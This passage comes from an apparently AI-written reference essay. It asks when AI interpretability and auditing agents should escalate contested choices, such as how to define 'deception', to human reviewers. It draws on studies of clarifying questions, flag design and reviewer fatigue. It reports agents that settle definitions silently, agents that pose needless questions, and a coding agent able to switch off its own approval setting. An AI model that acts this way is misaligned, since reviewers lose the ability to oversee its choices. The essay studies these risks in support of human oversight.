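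Almost every term in interpretability is contested, including "feature", "circuit" and "represents", so a strict version of the rule would send people most of the sentences in a report. It could also miss important choices that sound technical. For a developer deciding where to put a monitor, a circuit's evaluation metric may matter more than any dispute about the word "circuit". The rule is practical only if people write a short list of terms for the behaviour they want to prevent or permit. That list would include "deception" and "harm" but leave out most of the field's technical vocabulary.

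### Empirical and conceptual research

A simpler division of labour would give agents the empirical research and leave conceptual research to people. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a clear metric improved, such as a model's error in predicting text.
- In "normal science", they use experiments and mathematics to test an idea, even without a single metric.
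- In conceptual research, neither helps much, so they have to think and argue. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, forecasting the distant future and, within alignment, developing threat models and safety cases.

People have agreed on results much more reliably in normal science than in philosophy. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, and would use it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research. He counts circuit analysis and audits for hidden objectives as empirical, which might suggest that interpretability agents need little human help with concepts.

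One reader commented that ordinary measurement already depends on conceptual work. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release as signals, and found figures of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. The lower figure apparently came from timing how quickly the chemical left the gap between cells, on the unstated assumption that reabsorption removed it. The reader thinks most of it drifted away instead. Someone who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers and conclude that biology is messy.

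Carlsmith accepts that normal science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but classifies research by how it can be evaluated. For this reason Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's work on relativity as conceptual research, although it was a great conceptual breakthrough. Once someone suggests that the 1-millisecond figure measures the wrong thing, an experiment can test the suggestion. The reader answered that a person can usually check a missing idea that an AI system identifies, but has no comparable way to check the system's reply that nothing is missing.

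Carlsmith's answer works for the nerve cells because a better experiment can test the hidden identification assumption, but it doesn't work for the meaning of "deceives", which no experiment can settle. A single interpretability report can contain both kinds of choice, so classifying the whole field as empirical doesn't tell an agent which ones to escalate. The reader's point about missing ideas also strengthens the case for escalating choices by kind, because people can check a rerun that changes the conclusion but not an agent's statement that no alternative mattered.

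### Fixing definitions beforehand

People could answer many of these questions before the agent starts by setting a convention that defines the terms. The agent would then flag only departures from the convention and gaps in it. Every later audit would use the same definitions, so results would be comparable between models. Nobody could pick a definition after seeing which result it gives, and the people with authority over a term would already have decided what it means.

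Chen and colleagues ran their project largely in this way. People chose and checked the benchmarks for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, which they defined as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. Before training, each agent wrote a short description of its method, which the system froze so that the agent couldn't revise it after seeing the results. A monitor compared the description with the code, and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the description left out a detail needed to reproduce it. The agents still had enough freedom to beat the best human proposal on all seven problems for which experienced researchers submitted ideas, although the researchers couldn't refine theirs.

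But the project also shows how much the choice of a convention can affect a result without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, which they defined as a 95% confidence interval entirely below the original model's on any of three tests. All ten winning methods passed, although all ten lowered the model's score on the instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues report this and explain that the check rules out a collapse but not a smaller decline. A developer who reads only that the methods preserve general ability may assume a stricter standard.

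The deception benchmarks the agents tried to improve on came from MASK, which would label the fictional guard's answer dishonest. Anyone who adopts MASK as a convention also adopts its treatment of role-play.

A convention covers only the cases its writers anticipated. Suppose the staff in the audit adopt the narrowest definition, and the agent then finds a transcript in which a user asks for a misleading advertisement and the assistant writes one. The assistant means to mislead someone, but not the user. The definition doesn't settle whether this counts, so the agent should ask a human. Technical choices may have no convention to follow, because published methods can conflict, as they did in Mahale's grid.

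### Do agents know when to ask?

Each of these rules relies on the agent noticing that it needs an answer. The evidence on whether agents notice this comes from office work, coding and other tool use, not from interpretability, and mostly from models about a year old.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (*LHAW*, February 2026) took tasks that agents could at least partly complete and removed one or two pieces of information, such as the goal or the data source. They ran agents on the incomplete tasks to see which gaps caused consistent failure, which caused mixed outcomes and which made no difference. Five models then attempted the resulting 285 tasks with a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question.

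| Model | Tool use | Office work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Asking the user usually helped. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of tasks when it couldn't ask the user questions, 78% when it could, and 100% when the instructions were complete. But more questions weren't always better. GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a judge model found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any.

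Claude Sonnet 4.5 also asked fewer questions when told that the user was busy. Pu and colleagues told it either that the user was waiting to help, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. A sentence in the prompt can therefore crudely control how many questions an agent asks.

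When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident but wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice. "Deceives users" is also a vague phrase, so agents may make the same mistake when they define it. The study covers only missing information, not requests with several valid interpretations. Agents may do even worse with contested words, because nothing seems to be missing.

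*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports a similar weakness in coding and database tasks. When models had to decide whether to ask, each achieved only a fraction of its performance with full information. Models often held confident wrong beliefs and showed no sign of detecting that information was missing. Training helped a 32-billion-parameter model ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a much smaller model to ask about software problems, rewarding questions that were relevant to success and that users could plausibly answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

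According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that in everyday use, Claude Code pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. This comparison doesn't show whether it asks about the right things.

### When an answer comes too late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured how the value of an answer depends on when in a run the agent gets it. They took 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW* and supplied the missing information at fixed points, whether or not the agent had asked. Across more than 6,000 runs with four models, the results were clearest on the tool-use tasks. The figures below are the chance of at least one success in three attempts.

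| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal lost about three-quarters of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through the run. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway, although by 30% it added only 3 percentage points. The steep fall for goals may not generalize, because it comes from short tasks of 6 to 20 actions, and on the coding tasks even a late answer about the goal helped considerably.

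In a separate test, three models each completed 100 sessions on a set of seven office tasks and could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the tool-use tasks, asking about a missing goal that late would not have helped much.

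The meaning of "deceives" is closer to a goal than to an input, because the agent needs it before it can label any transcripts. Escalation by consequence is a problem here because the agent must finish the reruns before it knows whether to ask. A late answer does less damage in an audit than in many office tasks, since the agent can relabel the transcripts and retrain the probe, which loses computing time but can still produce the right result. The agent should still ask about contested terms in the task prompt at the start, but it can wait for the reruns before asking about thresholds and metrics.

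### Several agents, one person

A safety team may have many agents and only one person who can interpret its policy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this situation mathematically. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search existing records for it, ask the shared human, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model penalizes delays, searches and questions.

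They prove that no priority score based on one task alone always puts the questions in the best order. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the human should answer A first, which gives a total expected loss of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. Adding task C, which only the human can resolve, reverses the order. The expected loss is then 7.36 if the human answers B first and 7.65 if the human answers A first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the human free for C.

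Wang and colleagues then designed a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18 to 31% lower than under three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. They also tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol agents on purchasing tasks. When searches were expensive, it saved an average of 11.2% compared with a policy that ignored the other agents if the human was rarely available, but nothing if the human was always available. The 11.2% average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely between them, though it is close to the 9.4% their model predicts.

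In the model, an agent with other useful work should sometimes ask sooner, because it can work while it waits, and it can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. An auditing agent could submit a question about a threshold, test other thresholds while it waits, and withdraw the question if they all lead to the same conclusion. It shouldn't withdraw a question about the meaning of "deception" just because every definition it tried leads to the same conclusion, since its list of definitions may be incomplete.

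In the model, every answer is correct and agents never proceed on a guess, although an interpretability agent does guess when it adopts a definition without asking. Each question is also separate in the model, but if 20 audits use the word "deceives", one answer could apply to all of them. This is another reason to prefer a convention for common terms.

### Matching the choice to the action

The three rules work best together. People should set the definitions they can foresee needing and keep a short list of terms that always go to a human. For everything else, the agent can use reruns and the value-of-information calculation. It can then log the choice in its files, disclose it in the report, rerun the analysis under alternatives, or ask a human. It should log every choice, including the ones it asks about. *MatHarness* (2026), a system for automated research in materials science, does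 this by recording each human intervention and its type, so readers can trace a conclusion to both the agent's decisions and the human's.

| Type of choice | Action | Reason | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| File handling and plot style | Log | It almost never affects the claim | A file-size limit silently drops the longest transcripts |
| Random seed | Log, rerun with a number of seeds fixed in advance, and disclose the spread | More runs reduce the noise, and no human knows the "right" seed | Seeds produce different models, and the company will release only one |
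| Tool default, such as leaving out the opening marker | Log, and disclose if the main claim depends on it | Readers can't see a default that the agent never mentions | The agent doesn't know that the default exists |
| Identification assumption | Disclose, and test with a different experiment | Evidence can settle it | No feasible experiment can test it |
| Threshold | Rerun over a defensible range, and ask if the conclusion changes and the question is worth its cost | Most thresholds matter only near a boundary | Published values differ and nobody has defended any of them |
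| Evaluation metric for a circuit | Rerun and disclose, and ask what the reader will use the result for | The metric can change where the circuit appears to be | The reader knows the purpose but can't say which metric suits it |
| Unit of counting | Follow the reader's wording and disclose | A limit on conversations doesn't apply to statements | One conversation has 2 messages and another has 2,000 |
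| Contested term for behaviour that people want to prevent or permit | Use the agreed definition, or ask at the start if there is none, and disclose | The agent's alternatives may be incomplete, and people are accountable for the decision | Every known definition gives the same result today but may not for the next model |
| Gap in an agreed definition | Ask, with the cases that exposed it, and rerun both ways while waiting | Filling the gap extends the policy | The gap affects 3 transcripts out of 1,000 and can't change the conclusion |
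| Departure from an agreed definition | Ask before seeing the result, and disclose | The agent could otherwise choose the departure for its result | The agreed method fails halfway through, when the agent has already seen some results |

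## What makes a flag useful to the human reviewer

When an agent escalates a choice, a person receives a flag, a message that explains the choice and asks for a decision. That person may never have seen the agent's code. Suppose the staff in the invented audit receive the message "Labelling prompt applies belief inconsistency without an intent condition. Approve?" They would probably approve it without realising that their answer determines whether they have to act before release.

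Permission prompts for coding agents have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Approving a labelling prompt likewise settles the label of every transcript the prompt covers.

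### The parts of a flag

A flag needs at least five parts, filled in here for the audit.

| Part | Content for "deceives" |
|---|---|
| Claim affected | "The model deceives users in 6% of conversations", which puts the model above the 5% limit |
| Options in plain words | A: any false statement. B: a false statement that the model represents as false. C: the same as B, but only if the model makes it in order to mislead |
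| Examples on which the options disagree | The assistant gives the wrong year for a treaty and has no information that the year is wrong (counts under A only). A user asks the assistant to play a crooked jeweller, and in character it calls a brass ring gold (counts under A and B) |
| Result under each option | A: 14%, above the limit. B: 6%, above. C: 1.5%, below |
| The agent's default | B. If nobody answers, the agent will report all three rates and leave the verdict open |

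The last entry states which definition the agent would choose and what it will do if it gets no reply. If the agent proceeds with B without telling the reviewer, the flag only records the choice, as a log entry would.

Each option needs a description in words as well as an example. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) compared two ways of finding out what people want a program to do. Its 18 participants answered some multiple-choice questions that described the options in words and other questions that showed only raw inputs and outputs. For image editing and image search, the descriptions raised accuracy by 52% and 60%, although people took slightly longer to answer. An example alone doesn't show which of its details matter, so a reviewer who sees only the jeweller might think the question is about fraud.

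Descriptions alone are also not enough, because two people can both choose "in order to mislead" and still disagree about the jeweller. The agent can find good examples by comparing its labels under options B and C, which differ on 45 of the 1,000 transcripts. It should draw from these at random, because if it picked the example itself, a harmless joke would push the reviewer towards C and a lie about medication would push them towards B.

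A report may need several flags at once. *ARCS* (2026) studied systems that turn questions in ordinary language into database queries, and compared a structured list of ambiguities with a chat that raised them one by one. The list worked as well as the chat and required much less effort from users. When users would answer only a few questions, the chat did substantially worse. A third method, which listed complete interpretations of the question, did well with one ambiguity but badly with several. In the audit, the flags for "deceives" (three options) and "conversations" (two options) should therefore be separate items on one page. Combining them would give the reviewer six pairs of definitions to compare.

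### Before the run and after it

Asking before the run keeps the results from influencing the choice of definition, but people often can't define a behaviour until they have seen borderline cases. Transluce, an AI research organisation, built a rubric refinement agent for this problem as part of Docent, its tool for analysing transcripts of AI agents. The user describes a fuzzy behaviour such as "cheating". The refinement agent samples transcripts and proposes a rubric, which is a definition with a procedure that a language model can apply to every transcript. It explains how it interpreted the description, shows edge cases and asks questions. The user can mark transcripts that the rubric gets wrong, and the agent revises the rubric to correct the errors. They continue until the user is satisfied or the agent indicates that it is confident in the rubric, and the user then runs the rubric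 on the whole collection.

With this tool, the staff could have discussed the jeweller before anyone calculated a rate, if the sample contained such a case. In the audit, 4.5% of transcripts contain a known falsehood with no intent to mislead. A random sample of 20 transcripts would include none of them about 40% of the time (0.955²⁰ ≈ 0.40), and a sample of 100 would include none about 1% of the time.

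Transluce no longer recommends rubric refinement as a primary workflow. It now directs users to an analysis plan, which they can review and edit. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a coding agent writes the plan as a Python script. Some steps query the transcripts, and others have a language model read them. The web page that displays the plan is read-only, so users change the script or tell the coding agent to change it. Steps whose inputs haven't changed reuse their saved results, so users can rerun an analysis under another definition without repeating every step. Reviewers can also see the definition in the prompt for a reading step. But if they only read the definition, they may approve wording that they would have questioned after seeing an edge case like the jeweller.

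Some ambiguities appear only during the run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested this with agents that operate ordinary software. Clarifying the instructions beforehand raised GPT-5's success rate from 58% to 68%, and targeted feedback after failed attempts raised it to 73%. For the model Kimi, the figures were 51%, 56% and 73%. The feedback could address the mistake directly because it came from a simulated user with access to the task's evaluation signals, which people reading a deception rate don't have.

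An agent can also act first and rely on the user to correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and possibly receiving a correction. The agent did better than several baselines while asking fewer questions. Corrections work when the user can see the misreading. In an example from Gulati and colleagues, an agent builds a table for calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal ones. A user who knows the business would probably notice the wrong months. The staff who read "6%" see no comparable sign of a misreading, so an agent shouldn't rely on them to correct its interpretation of a word like "deceives".

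### Whether to show the results

ForkSCOPE, which compares the code and prose of many analyses, has an interactive viewer for the choices it finds. For each fork, a reviewer can see the options, how many analyses took each one, and how much the fork as a whole contributes to differences in the outcome. Balaji and colleagues deliberately left out the direction in which each option moves the outcome, because they want reviewers to check whether the options are well formed instead of looking for the path to an answer they prefer. In the football data, for example, a reviewer can learn that the method for calculating standard errors contributed more to differences in the verdicts than any other fork, but not which method favours a finding of bias. The contributions are rough estimates, because the statistical model behind them explained only about 29% of the variation in verdicts when tested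 on analyses it hadn't seen.

In the audit, if the company wants to release the model on Friday, staff who see the results would be tempted to choose definition C because it is convenient. But staff who see no results can't judge the stakes, and they may spend an hour on a choice that makes no difference. ForkSCOPE gives its operator more information for a different kind of question, whether two forks are really the same. It includes the evidence and how the map would change under each answer.

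Microsoft's *Rubric refinement workflow* is a precedent for showing information in stages. A language model grades an AI agent's answers from 1 to 5, and a person grades them too. One view hides the model's grades while the person is grading, because seeing them can bias human judgement, and a second view shows them.

The following order adapts that idea to flags. It is this reference's own proposal and is untested.

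1. The reviewer sees the claim, the options and the examples, plus a statement that the choice changes the conclusion. The results and the agent's default stay hidden.
2. The reviewer picks an option, or rejects them all, and writes a one-sentence reason. The system saves the answer with the time.
3. The system reveals the result under each option and the agent's default.
4. The reviewer may change the answer. The record keeps both answers and the reason for the change.

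If the agent asks before the run, only the first two steps apply, and it has to leave out the statement about the conclusion because it doesn't know the conclusion yet.

Hiding the results works only partly when definitions are nested. A reviewer who wants the model released can still guess which definition to choose, because C can't give a higher rate than B. But the reviewer can't tell whether B would also have been low enough. Changing the answer at the fourth step may be reasonable, for instance if further transcripts show that C excludes a kind of lie the staff care about. A reason based on those transcripts is easier to defend than one based on the release date, and others can see from the record which reason the reviewer gave.

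### Running both readings

An agent can sometimes avoid choosing a reading. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) presents a framework for checking research results that AI has produced. Its tools are for mathematics and statistics, but interpretability has the same underlying problem. A proof checker can guarantee that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is what the author meant. Similarly, the probe's 6% in the audit may be correct, but for the wrong kind of deception.

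Their system freezes the list of claims before any tool runs, so the agent can't swap a claim for an easier one. Published default rules then settle minor ambiguities, such as whether the natural numbers include zero, before there are any results. When one reading of a claim could be true and another false, the system checks each reading as a separate claim.

Their worked example includes the claim that the largest value of f(x) = xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The derivative, (1 − x)e⁻ˣ, is zero at x = 1, so the maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The claim is false if its author meant 0.37 as an exact value and true if they meant it as a rounded one, and only the author can say which. Two of the three tools refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, and the third was inconclusive on both.

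The framework reserves four points for human decisions:

- Before the run, the human states the claims, the conditions for accepting them and any reading that is too important to leave to a default rule.
- After the tools have run, the human reviews the readings the system used and the claims it split.
- An audit then compares what the tools checked with what the author claimed. For each mismatch, the human decides whether to retry, accept the result with a label, amend the claim or stop.
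- At the end, the human accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms who made the borderline decisions.

A "dialog report" records these decisions. It quotes the human word for word, counts how many times each side corrected the other, and credits each turning point to the human, the AI or both. It gives no overall percentage for the AI's share because a conceptual correction and a thousand lines of code can't be measured in the same unit.

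Splitting suits the audit. The agent would report the three rates as separate claims, and the staff would say which one the limit applies to. Splitting becomes unwieldy when several terms are ambiguous, since five terms with two readings each produce 32 versions of a claim. The mathematics tool splits only one ambiguity per claim. The second decision point also shows the human the readings together with their results, which ForkSCOPE's viewer avoids. The human can avoid that risk by fixing the reading at the first decision point.

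The example covers two short claims, and Eigner and colleagues didn't run the audit or the dialog report on it. They haven't measured how many mismatches the framework finds or how much human time it takes. The same AI model wrote the code for all three tools, so all three could contain the same misreading of a claim.

### Too many flags

Reviewers become less attentive as they handle more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission for its actions. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful,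 and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. These caveats do less to explain the decline within sessions.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The difference fits the idea that people look harder at a few substantial questions than at many small ones, though plans may also need changing more often than single commands.

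Agents currently ask many questions that people don't need to answer. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) examined 609 questions that agents asked while carrying out computer tasks for simulated users. Only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent turned written briefs into engineering designs. When allowed to ask questions, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings but also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete.

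One way to reduce needless questions is to let the agent ask only about details it has marked as assumed. In the engineering test, this removed the needless questions about complete briefs but lost three correct outcomes, because the agent didn't ask about some of the items it had marked. An interpretability agent could likewise fill in a template entry for "deceives", record that it chose the definition itself, and never raise a flag. A program could instead create the flag from the entry whenever the term is on a list of those people want to define themselves.

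### Deference and disagreement

A reviewer who isn't sure what to choose can accept the agent's suggestion, like the researcher who followed an agent's top recommendation 80% of the time. Docent makes this even easier with an "Approve All" button, which accepts every pending step of a plan, and an account setting that can approve steps automatically. The coding agent that writes the plan can override that setting in its script to turn automatic approval on or off. Hiding the agent's suggestion until the reviewer has answered would remove the easiest way to defer to the agent.

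*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests several other remedies. A team can track whether a reviewer asks for more evidence when the stakes rise, since one who no longer asks is probably not reviewing anymore. It can rotate people between tasks to prevent fatigue, and exclude reviewers who benefit if the AI's output is approved. In the audit, this would rule out the manager responsible for Friday's release. A safety team could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally plant a flag with a known answer, such as one whose default contradicts the written policy, to measure how often its reviewers notice.

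Careful reviewers will still disagree. In ForkSCOPE, three authors independently judged whether pairs of code excerpts made the same analytic decision, and two raters agreed about 82% of the time. The raters knew the system well, and the question had little to do with values. Reviewers would probably agree less often about what counts as deception.

Two reviewers who answer separately and disagree should compare the examples they would label differently. If one of them misunderstood an option, the agent should rewrite it. If they understand the options but disagree about what the limit is for, another reviewer's vote won't help much. The people who set the limit have to decide, and if they can't, the staff's policy is unfinished.

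### An experiment on readers

No published experiment appears to have tested such flags on people who read interpretability reports. Evaluations of interpretability agents mostly avoid human judges. Haklay and colleagues, for example, looked for an automated method because manual evaluation is too slow for this kind of research.

The closest evidence comes from a study of marketing and sales professionals. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked them to find flaws in an AI system's analyses of sales data. Participants were warned that the AI often made mistakes, and those who did best were offered a bonus. The first ten participants still missed serious flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge to spot. They were better at spotting faulty steps than noticing when a step was missing, so reviewers may also overlook definitions that a report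 leaves unstated.

Another 18 people reviewed analyses that Virk and Liu had broken into clear steps. For half of the tasks, each participant also saw two alternatives to each of the AI's decisions. On four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found by far the most flaws, although these flaws were mostly unrelated to the alternatives. On three others, they found fewer than people who saw the steps alone. In one of these three, the AI was meant to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw the steps alone noticed this, compared with four of the nine who also saw the alternatives. With groups this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Some participants recognised when an alternative was better than the AI's choice and others didn't, regardless of their experience or the time they spent.

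Many of these alternatives were technical, such as another measure of prediction error, and came without results or examples. A flag with all five parts might therefore do better, but we would need an experiment to find out.

The main obstacle to testing flags is that a contested definition has no correct answer to score against. Researchers could get around this by giving each participant one of two memos about the purpose of the limit. One would say that the company wants to stop users from acting on false information, and the other that it wants to catch models that deliberately mislead people. In the audit, "above the limit" is the right conclusion under the first memo, and "below the limit" is right under the second. Each participant would then read the report with no flags, with complete flags, or with flags that reveal the results in stages. Some reports should contain definitions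 that don't affect the conclusion, so that researchers can count how often flags waste a reader's time. Researchers could also offer half of the participants a bonus if the model passes, to test whether hiding the results at first makes people less likely to choose the definition that earns them the bonus.

Evaluations of flags should measure the reviewer's decision, not how helpful the reviewer found the flag. *Insights Generator* (2026) provides a model. Software engineers used diagnostic reports to modify AI agents without knowing which system had written each report, and the experimenters then measured how the modified agents performed on a separate benchmark.

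To detect a rise in correct decisions from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

participants. If flags raise the share of correct decisions from 50% to 70%, that is about 90 people per group. Showing that staged flags raise it further, from 70% to 80%, would take about 290 per group.

The memo also removes the hardest part of the real task, which is deciding what the limit is for when staff may not have agreed on it. Another group could answer the flags without a memo, with each person seeing a different random sample of examples. If the sample strongly affected which definition people chose, a single reviewer's answer would be a poor basis for a policy.
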